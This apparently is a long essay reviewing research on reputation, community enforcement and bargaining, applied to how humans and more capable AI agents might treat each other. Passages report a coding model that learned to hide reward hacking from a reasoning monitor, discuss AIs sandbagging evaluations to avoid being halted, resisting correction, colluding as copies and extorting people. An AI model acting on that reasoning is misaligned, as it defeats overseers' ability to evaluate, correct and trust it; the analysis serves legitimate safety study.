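In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) simulated 100 players with public scores. In each encounter, one player could give up 0.1 of its payoff to add 1 to another player's. Helping raised a player's score by one, and refusing lowered it by one. Each player had a fixed rule for how high a recipient's score had to be to get help, and players with higher payoffs left more offspring. Players had only two or three encounters in a lifetime and almost never met the same partner twice. After 166 generations, every player followed the rule of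 helping anyone whose score was not negative.

Cooperation was less stable when offspring could occasionally adopt a different rule. Players who helped everyone gradually replaced some of those who checked scores, because both did equally well while everyone was helping. Defectors then spread by exploiting the players who helped everyone, until players who checked scores drove the defectors out again.

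Cooperation also depended on what share of the group saw each encounter. With about ten bystanders per encounter, cooperative rules made up on average 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. In a simplified version of the model, Nowak and Sigmund proved that cooperation can be stable only if the chance of knowing another player's record is greater than the helper's loss divided by the recipient's gain. With the numbers above, that chance has to be more than 10 per cent. If the helper lost half as much as the recipient gained, it would have to be more than 50 per cent.

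Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know nothing beyond their own experience. *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey by Wolitzky (2022), explains how. Each player cooperates until a partner defects against them, and then defects against everyone. The cheat's victim defects against later partners, who do the same to theirs, until the defection reaches the cheat. A patient player can foresee this and so has a reason not to cheat.

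It is hard to believe that cheating would be noticed and remembered in a large society, and Wolitzky describes a result that shows why. Suppose that 1 per cent of 10,000 anonymous players, or about 100, always defect. If a calculating player starts defecting too, there are 101 defectors, which makes almost no difference to how others treat that player later. Every calculating player can reason this way, so cooperation almost disappears in a large enough population, however patient the players are.

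Recognising each other's faces isn't enough to deter cheating if any two people rarely meet. Gossip can solve this problem by spreading detailed records through a large population, as people tell each partner what they know about everyone else. Kandori also proved that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a suitable label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates these labels systematically.

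### Merchants and online sellers

Wolitzky describes an experiment in Kampala in which people chose how much money to give to someone else. Givers were equally generous to members of their own ethnic group and to others when recipients couldn't see who they were, but gave more to their own group when recipients could. The experimenters concluded that givers feared punishment, which is easier to carry out within a group. Being seen may therefore matter mainly when the people watching can punish.

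The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite them in *Sustaining Cooperation* as a prominent case of a community enforcing its own norms. Avner Greif (1993) argued from the traders' letters that they shared news about their agents and would all refuse to hire an agent who had cheated one of them. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) reread the evidence, found little support for such collective punishment, and argued that the traders also relied on courts. Greif rejected their reading, so the Maghribis are an uncertain example of what reputation can do without law.

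*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) provides better evidence of what a good record is worth to a seller today. It reports an experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards who had a net score of more than 2,000 positive ratings. The dealer prepared pairs of similar lots and sold one of each pair, chosen at random, under the usual name and the other under one of seven new names. Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay about 8 per cent more to the established name. It sold 63 per cent of its lots, compared with 56 per cent for the new names, although that difference could be due to chance.

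This premium gives a rough idea of how well reputation deters fraud. Suppose a dealer could save half the price of a lot by sending worthless cards, but would then have to start again under a new name. The dealer would gain 50 per cent of the price of one sale and lose about 8 per cent on each later one, so after seven later sales the fraud would have lost more money than it made. If the chance of getting caught were only one in two, this would take thirteen sales. A dealer who sells dozens of lots a week would therefore do better to stay honest, unless they were about to retire.

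In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new sellers one or two negative ratings, which complained that goods were not as described. The ratings had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay, but the experiment was small, with 35 pairs of lots. A public record can deter cheating only if people read it, and many of these buyers may not have, because they had to click through to see the complaints.

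A record of cheating also depends on people reporting it. According to Wolitzky, eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 often retaliated against bad ratings with bad ratings of their own, which discouraged cheated buyers from reporting. In 2008 eBay changed its rules so that only sellers received ratings. Resnick and colleagues report that about half of buyers left feedback even though they had little to gain from it, and attribute this to courtesy. Buyers who cared only about their own gain would probably leave much less feedback, so a system that works well among people might not work among agents that don't care about each other.

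### New names, honest mistakes and untraceable harm

A caught cheat who can return under a new name loses only whatever advantage established traders have over newcomers. In the model in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999), newcomers replace a fixed share of players after each round. If names are permanent, players can sustain almost full cooperation by defecting against anyone who cheated in the previous round. But a cheat who can get a new name for free can escape this punishment by coming back as a newcomer.

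The remedy is for established players to sometimes defect against newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway until they have a record of their own. Nobody then wants to cheat and start again under a new name, because they would be treated as a newcomer. But honest newcomers are treated the same way, which lowers the average payoff. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is about 5 per cent below that of full cooperation, and if a fifth leave, it is about 11 per cent below. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does appreciably better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes.

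Charging a fee for each new name would avoid this waste if everyone were equally rich, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats would keep out poor, honest people. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single permanent pseudonym for each community. An intermediary would check that nobody received two, and encryption would stop even the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belonged to whom. People could then stay anonymous but could not shed a bad record.

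Mistaken accusations also weaken deterrence. Suppose that in each round, the other player wrongly concludes with probability *f* that an honest player has cheated, and then defects for good. Honesty is now worth less, because an honest player may lose the relationship anyway. The required chance of detection rises to

*q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2*f*.

At a discount factor of 0.9, a 5 per cent chance of false accusation raises the minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 11 to 21 per cent. Suspicious partners may catch more cheats, but they give others less reason to be honest if they also accuse many innocent people.

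The problem is worse when a whole community acts on unclear evidence. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models joint ventures that can fail even if both partners do their part. Later partners see only that a venture failed, not who was to blame. They must sometimes punish people with failures on their record, or nobody would have a reason to cooperate. But some of those people are innocent, and punishing them makes their later ventures fail too, which damages the records of more innocent people.

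The more a player can gain by cheating, the fewer honest failures cooperation can survive. Fudenberg and Wolitzky consider only equilibria in which two partners never settle for mutual defection when they could both do better by cooperating. With the standard payoffs, where a lone defector gets 5, any chance of an honest failure rules out cooperation. If a lone defector got 4, honest ventures would have to succeed at least eight times in nine. If a lone defector got 3.2, some cooperation could survive even if about two thirds of honest ventures failed. Fixed partnerships cope better with honest failures, because the effects don't spread to other people. Reputation among strangers is therefore better suited to small favors than to dealings where one betrayal would be very profitable.

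Some harms are hard to trace to anyone. When pollution slowly makes people ill, for example, the victims may blame bad luck or the wrong factory. To punish the agent responsible, others have to notice the harm, realise that someone caused it and work out who did. If their chances of succeeding at these steps are 90, 50 and 20 per cent, the agent faces only a 9 per cent chance of punishment, even though its victims nearly always know that they have suffered. At a discount factor of 0.9, that isn't enough to deter cheating in the standard game.

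### Copies and logs

AI agents could be much harder or much easier to hold to account than people, depending on how others identify them. Someone who runs an AI system can copy it, give each copy a different name and close any account that gets a bad record. The copies could also recommend each other, making one agent's praise for itself look like recommendations from many independent agents.

It would be harder to give permanent pseudonyms to AI agents than to people. Friedman and Resnick's scheme relies on each person having one true identity, but it is unclear whether a thousand copies of a system are one agent or a thousand. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes tools for tying an agent's actions to the agent itself, its user or another responsible party. If the record of an agent's behavior belongs to a company, the company has a reason to supervise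 the agent. But a misaligned agent may not mind damaging the company's reputation, so this works only if the company can control it.

Copying can also strengthen deterrence. Suppose 100 copies share a goal, and everyone stops cooperating with all of them if one gets caught cheating. The cheating copy gains 2, but if it is caught, the copies together lose 200 in every later round. At a discount factor of 0.9, a 0.11 per cent chance of detection is enough to make them prefer honesty. If people instead blame only the copy that cheated, and another can take over its work the next day, the copies lose almost nothing.

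In the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Byrnes points out that many AIs could have identical goals and communicate far faster than people in an organisation. This would make conspiracies safer for those involved. If ten human conspirators each have a 5 per cent chance of informing on the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 40 per cent. AI copies that want exactly the same outcome have no conflict of interest that would lead them to inform on each other.

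A developer may also retrain an AI system and keep selling it under the same name. Retraining can change the system's behavior suddenly, which rarely happens with people, so its past record becomes weaker evidence of what it will do.

Logs, however, make cheating easier to discover, because a computer can record everything an agent does and keep the record indefinitely. This matters most for patient agents. If others would discover a single act of cheating only 100 rounds later, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would still be deterred by a 2.8 per cent chance of discovery, compared with 1 per cent if discovery were immediate. At a discount factor of 0.9, even certain discovery 100 rounds later would not be enough. But a log can deter an agent only if the agent expects people to still be able to punish it when they read the log.

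Developers can also log the reasoning that many AI systems write out before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another that was learning to write code. The monitor caught far more cheating on the coding tests when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers also trained the coding model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it eventually learned to cheat without revealing its intentions, so even a complete log of its reasoning became much less useful as evidence.

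### Whether safe ways to cheat are rare or rarely sought

Barnett expects that deception would mostly fail. Byrnes replies that people rarely search hard enough to know whether it would. He suspects that if he or Barnett spent months studying how to get away with theft or murder, as they have with AI or economics, they would find options with a negligible chance of getting caught.

Barnett's argument that institutions adapt to successful cheating is convincing for methods that people can see working. But a fraud that nobody discovers looks like honest success, so others don't know to copy it and institutions don't know to respond. The failure of most known forms of cheating is therefore little evidence of how well unknown forms work.

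Barnett and Byrnes could both be right about people. Suppose that one in every thousand opportunities to cheat is safe. Someone who considers ten has about a 1 per cent chance of finding a safe one, while an agent that considers 10,000 is almost certain to find one. Cheating would then usually be a mistake for anyone who tried it casually, as Barnett believes, but an agent that searched hard enough would still find ways to do it safely, as Byrnes fears.

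The agent would also have to recognise the safe opportunities. If it wrongly judged one in a hundred unsafe opportunities to be safe, it would make about ten mistakes for every safe opportunity it found, so more than 90 per cent of those it thought safe would not be. Searching for more opportunities would not improve that proportion. If it misjudged only one unsafe opportunity in 100,000, about 99 per cent of those it thought safe would be safe. So the danger depends more on how well an agent can judge the risk of detection than on how many schemes it can think of. Overseers can make that risk harder to judge by keeping some of their checks secret.

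Byrnes also cites the career of an acquaintance whom Byrnes describes as a sociopath. The man started as a lab technician, took too much credit for an important paper and became a professor. He recruited students whose visas made it hard for them to leave, so that he could pressure them to do whatever he wanted. He now heads research at a major American university. Byrnes adds that many political leaders have also succeeded through ruthlessness.

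These examples show that ruthless people can succeed, but not that ruthlessness usually helps. People remember famous tyrants and successful professors, and rarely hear about equally ruthless people whose careers ended early. Looking only at prisons would give the opposite impression, because they hold the people who got caught.

A fairer test measures personality before anyone knows who will succeed. In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, Anderson and colleagues (2020) compared people's personalities before they began their careers with how much power they had at work about 14 years later. Disagreeable people had gained no more power than others. They behaved more aggressively, which seemed to help them, but they were also less generous, which seemed to hurt them about as much.

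This is evidence against the idea that nasty people generally get ahead, and the study wasn't limited to people who succeeded. It is weaker evidence about secret cheating. Colleagues can easily see that someone is aggressive or selfish, whereas someone like Hume's knave would take care to seem pleasant. Such a person would also have a reason to give misleading answers on a personality questionnaire, so it might not identify them. Power at work is also only one measure of success, and it doesn't include money stolen without anyone noticing.

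Research on psychopathic traits, which include callousness and lack of remorse, is similarly mixed. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined many studies and found that people with more of these traits were slightly more likely to become leaders, but slightly less effective in the role. This would fit with callous people making a good first impression that fades as others get to know them. However, many such studies cover only people who already have jobs, so they leave out anyone whose behavior kept them from being hired or got them fired.

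It is also unclear how far these findings apply to AI. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, Nerantzi (2025) examines the popular comparison between AI agents and psychopaths and notes that both lack moral emotions. But Byrnes points out that human sociopaths also tend to be impulsive, seek thrills and dislike thinking about boring details, all of which make them easier to catch. An AI without those weaknesses might succeed where callous people fail, if the weaknesses are why callous people don't do better. But if callous people do badly mainly because others learn to avoid them, an AI would face the same problem as long as others could identify and avoid it.

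## What a much stronger agent would still have reason to give

An agent strong enough to mistreat others openly still has a reason to offer them a deal if it would lose anything by fighting them. The more they could make it lose, the better the deal it has reason to offer.

### Why some bargain usually beats war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight. War destroys things both sides want, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war would have produced.

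In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Otherwise each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. In general, suppose one side wins with probability *p*, and its losses from fighting are *a* and the other side's are *b*, both as fractions of what they are fighting over. Then both prefer any peaceful split that gives the first side a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

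A bargain in this range can still be a poor one. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses a version in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize whoever wins, so fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*). The table sets *d* at 20 per cent.

| Weaker side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Most the stronger side would give |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 20% | 16% | 36% |
| 5% | 4% | 24% |
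| 0% | 0% | 20% |

If war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, two equal sides can each insist on 40 per cent, but a side that would lose nineteen wars in twenty can insist on only 4 per cent. The weaker side might get as much as 24 per cent, because the two sides also have to divide the 20 per cent that peace saves, but a stronger agent that bargains well and doesn't care about the weaker one will keep nearly all of that saving. If the stronger agent were certain to win and war would destroy only 1 per cent of the prize, it would never give more than 1 per cent.

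Rational sides can also fail to reach a deal that would leave both better off than fighting. If both people in Fearon's example are sure they would win, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. They can't easily settle who would win by talking, since each gains by misrepresenting their strength.

Fearon also describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Suppose whoever strikes first wins the $100 four times in five. Striking first is then worth $60 to each person, so keeping both peaceful would take $120, more than the $100 they have to divide. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states have often been that large, and thinks they more often make war more likely by narrowing the bargaining range.

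### Bargains that amount to extortion

In the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett cites Fearon to argue that different values don't by themselves lead rational agents to fight. Byrnes replies that their bargain may be what people normally call extortion. An AI that could double its wealth by starting a pandemic might offer not to start one if people doubled its wealth instead. Both sides would prefer this to the pandemic, but people would be paying only to avoid a harm the AI had threatened.

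Byrnes doubts that the AI would make the offer. It might get away with releasing a pathogen in secret, but not after publicly threatening to do so. If people did meet its demand, the same AI or another one could repeat the threat minutes later and demand far more.

Byrnes expects the terms to get worse as war becomes less risky for AIs and people have less to offer. Eventually the AIs might offer people a painless death in exchange for not resisting. Even this could be better for both sides than a violent war, so people might not survive even if Fearon's argument holds.

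Barnett answers that people would still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth that people could pay the extortionists and still have something like a comfortable retirement. Barnett admits to not having fully defended this.

However, bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if bargaining failed (its disagreement point), which can be lower than the no-interaction baseline. Suppose people produced 100 before AI, and people and AIs together can produce 1,000. If a conflict would leave people with 40, they can insist on only 40, although they had 100 before and the total has grown tenfold.

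Growth does help people if their prospects in a conflict improve along with it. Four per cent of 1,000 is 40, but 4 per cent of 10,000 is 400, or four times what people had at the start. So a small share doesn't have to mean poverty, and Barnett could be right even if people were much weaker, as long as they had some way to hold on to that share.

### Comparative advantage and the missing option

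An AI that had nothing to fear from people might still want to buy their work. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Economists say Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less than Alice by preparing one.

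The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could keep well-paid jobs for this reason even if AI became better than them at everything, though he says this is not certain. Salib and Goldstein apply the idea to their example of an AI that searches for prime numbers. It might hire people to maintain its servers and pay them with a vaccine formula, because doing the maintenance itself would take effort away from its search.

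But Alice has only so many hours, while an AI can copy itself, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. An AI is limited by the computers and energy available to run the copies. Suppose Alice could create a second Alice wherever she had a spare office. Hiring Betty saves her $200 once a year, but taking Betty's office would bring in another $1,000 an hour, because a second Alice could work there. The second Alice could also do the tax return.

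Comparative advantage shows that Alice gains more by trading with Betty than by leaving her alone, but Alice might gain even more by taking the resources Betty lives on. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* similarly argues that if an AI could do people's work with fewer physical resources than it takes to keep them alive, it would gain by using the resources that keep them alive to run more AI.

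People could lose out even if nobody robbed them. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage people can live on. If someone's work is worth $10 a day to an AI, they can sell it for at most $10, which isn't enough if a day's food costs $20.

AIs might also want to buy land, energy or materials that they could use better than the current owners. Salib and Goldstein think this could keep the peace for a while, because war would destroy some of what the AIs wanted to buy. But once the AIs had bought it all, they would have no reason to deal with people unless human labor was still valuable. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could prolong the peace by building a system to destroy valuable resources automatically if AIs seized power. That would give people leverage without offering the AIs anything they needed.

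### How much leverage people would need

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, puts dependence and threats into one model. People and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources, and three quantities determine whether a deal can leave people as well off as they were before AI:

- *Independence* (θ) is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI would keep without people's labor, institutions and infrastructure. At 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at 1 it loses nothing.
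- *The cost humans can impose* (γ) is what the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- *The share humans need* (*x*ₕ) is the fraction of resources that would make people as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people. If it gives them a share *x* in return for their cooperation, it produces 1 − *x* of its maximum. If bargaining fails, it has all the resources but produces only θ, and the conflict costs it γ. It therefore accepts the deal only if

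1 − *x* > θ − γ, and so *x* < 1 − θ + γ.

For people to do at least as well as before, *x*ₕ must be below this limit.

The AI's technology also makes resources more productive in human hands. If resources become ten times as productive, people need only 10 per cent of them. At 95 per cent independence, people's cooperation is worth 5 per cent of the AI's potential output, so to get that 10 per cent they must also be able to impose a loss of more than 5 per cent. The table gives the loss required in other cases.

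| AI's independence | Twice as productive (people need 50%) | Ten times (10%) | A hundred times (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Above 0% | None | None |
| 95% | Above 45% | Above 5% | None |
| 100% | Above 50% | Above 10% | Above 1% |

The AI's capability doesn't appear in this condition. An AI that becomes twice as productive produces twice as much with or without people's help, so their help is worth the same fraction of its output as before. Capability does matter indirectly. If people can destroy 100 units of output, that is 10 per cent of the output of an AI producing 1,000 units, but only 1 per cent of the output of one producing 10,000. Mohseni also assumes that more capable AIs will be more independent, but acknowledges that this might not happen if the economy keeps producing new tasks for people.

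Missing the condition isn't always a disaster. In Mohseni's calculations, each extra unit of resources benefits people less than the one before, so if they need 10 per cent and get 5, they are still about 62 per cent as well off as they were before AI. At full independence, though, people who can't impose any cost may get nothing.

Meeting the condition isn't enough either, because it shows only that the AI would accept such a deal if it had to. An AI with all the bargaining power would offer people just enough to keep them working, or whatever they could get through conflict if that was more. Suppose 4 per cent of resources would sustain the workers and industries the AI needs. Even an AI that could produce nothing without people could then hold them to 4 per cent, as long as conflict would leave them even worse off, and they would be about half as well off as before.

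People also weaken their own position by competing with each other. If several groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. Whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, then has the leverage. In an example Mohseni computed, a small elite with this control is better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost fully independent, even if the AI cares about nobody. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them long before that point.

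### How much the AI would have to care

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't make it worse off, they keep their former standard of living only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents this care as a number α between 0 and 1, with the AI weighting human welfare by α and its own goal by 1 − α.

Human welfare before AI is about 0.63 in the model, and the AI's capability, κ, is how much it produces for its own goal from all the resources. Leaving people the share they need costs the AI κ*x*ₕ in output and gives them welfare of 0.63. The AI gains by doing this only if 0.63α > (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ, and so

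α > κ*x*ₕ / (κ*x*ₕ + 0.63).

If people need 10 per cent of resources, an AI with a capability of 10 must have an α above 1/1.63, or about 0.61. At a capability of 1,000, α must be above 100/100.63, or about 0.99. These are lower bounds. An AI with all the bargaining power would need an α above 0.73 at a capability of 10 and above 0.996 at 1,000, because it stops giving as soon as the next unit of resources would advance its own goal more than people's welfare.

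The particular numbers mean little because they depend on the units in which Mohseni measures welfare and output. The more important result is that the required care approaches 1 as capability grows. To derive this, Mohseni assumes that as an AI with an insatiable goal becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth more and more to it compared with what that unit is worth to people. An insatiable goal is one that more resources always help to achieve, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

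That comparison could change if technology helped people as much as it helped the AI. At a capability of 1,000, if people could also use resources a thousand times as productively, they would need only 0.1 per cent of those resources and the bound would fall back to 0.61. Mohseni doubts that people's needs can keep shrinking like this, because people will always need some land, food and energy.

A satiable goal is one that an AI can achieve well enough to have little use for anything more. An AI that wanted only to keep one factory running might need 60 per cent of the world's resources at most, and would lose nothing by leaving people the rest. It might still want a little extra as insurance, but if this raised the factory's chance of survival only from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, a small risk of conflict or a little concern for people could outweigh the benefit. Mohseni therefore lists ways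 of making AI goals satiable among the tools people should develop while they still have leverage.

But people may want to be able to correct an AI as well as get resources from it, and even an AI with a satiable goal has a reason to resist correction. In Mohseni's model of this case, the AI has all the bargaining power and no amount of wealth can compensate people for losing all control. Suppose control makes up a fifth of what people value and the AI has fully achieved its goal. To let people keep full control, the AI needs an α of at least 0.33 if they would correct it 10 per cent of the time, and at least 0.82 if they would correct it 90 per cent of the time. So the more effectively people oversee an AI, the more it has to care about them before it will accept their oversight.

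### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

An AI that still depended on people might promise to keep treating them well once it no longer needed them. Powell's model shows why people would have little reason to believe that promise.

Suppose people and an AI divide a fixed amount each round. A war would permanently destroy 20 per cent of it and give the rest to the winner. Each side has an even chance of winning now, but from the next round on the AI's chance will be 95 per cent. If people fight now, they can expect 40 per cent of the original amount each round. If they keep the peace, they can get at most the whole amount this round and 24 per cent in each later round, because the AI could then expect 76 per cent from a war and won't accept less.

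With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting now is worth 0.4/0.1 = 4 to people. Keeping the peace is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.24/0.1 = 3.16, so they do better to fight. Both sides would do better still if the AI could bind itself to give people 45 per cent in every round, since people would get 4.5 and the AI 5.5, instead of the 4 that each expects from war. But as soon as the AI became stronger, it could demand 76 per cent instead of 55.

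Patience makes the problem worse here. At a discount factor of 0.5, fighting is worth only 0.8 to people and peace up to 1.24, because they put more value on what they get in this round. Fighting becomes the better choice at a discount factor of about 0.79. For very patient sides, Powell shows that the declining side will fight if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the increase in the other side's chance of winning. With *d* at 20 per cent, Δ must be more than 25 percentage points. If the AI's chance rose only to 70 per cent and stayed there, people could still get up to 44 per cent afterwards, and they would have no reason to fight. Postponing a large, sudden increase wouldn't solve the problem, because people would face the same choice in the round before it.

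Fearon argues that the declining side starts a war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. In another of Fearon's models, each side's odds of winning depend on how much territory it holds, so a side that gives up territory today is weaker tomorrow. People who paid AIs in computers or energy could have the same problem.

People might also be able to stop AI development without a war. Mohseni finds that they will do this if they expect continued development to leave them worse off, even when both sides could gain from it. A binding commitment by the AI would avoid this loss, but it would have to hold an AI that might later outwit its enforcers. Mohseni therefore argues that people should develop ways of binding AIs while they can still stop development.

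People would also have to know when to halt an AI. If they halt any AI that they know to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to perform badly on tests deliberately. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 to the AI and evaluators catch 60 per cent of such attempts. Hiding its ability then gains it 40 on average, so it hides its ability if the effort reduces its payoff by less than 40. The same is true of an AI that cares about people, if it values what it could do by continuing. Catching an AI hiding its ability would therefore not prove that it was misaligned, and Mohseni advises against deciding whether to halt AIs on the basis of capability alone. Hidden strength could also make war more likely, because people who underestimated an AI might reject the best terms it was willing to offer.

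### Whether powerless people are worth harming

Barnett's argument that people become less of an obstacle as they lose power covers only one motive for harming them. An AI may also want their land and energy, which don't become less useful to it as people lose power.

Suppose people's resources are worth 10 to an AI. If it would lose 15 by taking them, it leaves people alone. If people later become weak enough that it would lose only 5, it gains by taking the resources, even though people are now less of an obstacle. Similarly, a mining company can want the land that hunter-gatherers live on even if they have never interfered with its business.

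Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people lose nothing if an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything of theirs. But an AI could leave them worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. According to Mohseni, Smith allows for this in the argument about jobs. If energy can be turned into computing power, it might be profitable to let people starve in order to run more AI.

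People's ability to negotiate, which Barnett counts in their favor, makes a deal easier to reach but doesn't give them more to offer. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett suggests that people might keep up with AI by enhancing their abilities or uploading their minds to computers. That would give them more to offer if they managed it before losing their leverage. Barnett also compares people to the elderly, whom younger people protect partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Today's AIs might likewise protect weaker agents because they expect later AIs to surpass them, although this depends on how those later AIs would respond.

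Barnett's position is strongest if AIs have goals that limited resources can satisfy, or can get resources more easily elsewhere. An AI that already had 10,000 units of resources would increase its total by only 0.1 per cent if it took 10 from people. If it had little use for more, even a slight risk of losing some of the 10,000 could deter it. But if it valued every unit equally, it would take the 10 unless it expected to lose at least that much as a result.

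## How unequal partners have treated each other in experiments, nature and history

If a stronger agent gives a weaker one only what it has to, unequal partners should still cooperate, but on worse terms for the weaker one and only as long as the stronger one needs the cooperation.

### Holding a partner to a smaller share

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that hold a partner to a small share without ending cooperation. Game theorists had long assumed, wrongly, that neither player could force the other into an unfair split.

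An extortioner of this kind needs to remember only the previous round. In one of their examples, with the standard payoffs, it cooperates 11 times in 13 if both players cooperated in the last round, and never if both defected. It cooperates half the time if only the extortioner cooperated, and 7 times in 26 if only the partner did. With these odds, the extortioner's long-run average payoff exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as the partner's does, whatever the partner does. The partner can therefore gain only by making the extortioner gain three times as much, and it does best by always cooperating.

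The multiple of three is called the extortion factor, and the extortioner can choose a higher one. The table gives the average payoffs per round when the partner always cooperates, calculated from Press and Dyson's formula.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner | Partner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 5.44 |
| 100 | 4.31 | 1.03 | 5.34 |

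An extortioner soon gains little by demanding more. Raising the extortion factor from 10 to 100 adds only 0.18 to its payoff per round and leaves the partner with almost no reason to cooperate.

Both players have the same moves and payoffs here, so the extortioner's advantage comes entirely from sticking to its strategy. At an extortion factor of three, a partner who always defects gives up 0.91 per round and deprives the extortioner of 2.73. That could be worthwhile if it made the extortioner relent, but it can't if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it.

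People resist extortion even when cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. Half faced extortionate programs and half faced generous ones, which let their partners come out ahead. Both kinds made cooperation profitable to a similar degree, but the students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with the extortionate programs, compared with 68 per cent with the generous ones.

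The extortioners earned more than their partners but less than the generous programs did. The strictest extortioner, which used a factor of three, averaged about 19 cents a round, but would have averaged about 37 with a partner who always cooperated. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortioners refused to cooperate at all. More than half of all participants said concern for equality had affected their decisions.

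This resistance may depend on people thinking that their partner is human. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment with longer games, in which people knew they were playing against a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortioners ended up averaging more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. People may see no point in punishing a machine, but the longer games also gave them more time to learn that they earned more by giving in.

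The extortioner's motives matter too. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human extortioners who could win a bonus for finishing ahead of their partners kept extorting them even when those partners withheld cooperation. Without the bonus, extortion would not have been worthwhile. An AI competing with other AIs for dominance might likewise care more about staying ahead than about how much it earned.

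### When one player can replace the other

In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) had one player play a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two partners for 60 rounds. In 29 groups, that player had the power to replace one partner every ten rounds with a fourth person, who had been sitting out and earning nothing. In another 17 groups, nobody could be replaced.

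Hilbe and colleagues counted players as extortioners if they cooperated clearly less than their partners did but still made it profitable for those partners to cooperate. Thirteen of the 29 players who could replace a partner were extortioners, compared with one of the 17 who couldn't. A partner who cooperated less than the other had a 61 per cent chance of being replaced, so partners had good reason to put up with unfair treatment.

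Among the players who could replace their partners, extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners earned 16.1. The other players earned 22.1 cents, as did their partners. This is roughly what bargaining theory predicts. The weaker players lost much of their share but still earned more than the 10 cents that mutual defection would have paid. The players chose whether to extort, so some of the difference could reflect the partners they happened to have.

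Sixteen of the 29 did not take advantage of their position in this way. Some may have cared about fairness or about what the others thought of them. An agent that cared about neither would have had less reason to hold back.

But power doesn't guarantee that extortion will work. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

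### Unequal resources

Partners can also differ in how much they have to contribute. Suppose two players split 100 tokens each round, and each decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally between them. If both put in everything, each ends up with 80 tokens, however they split the original 100.

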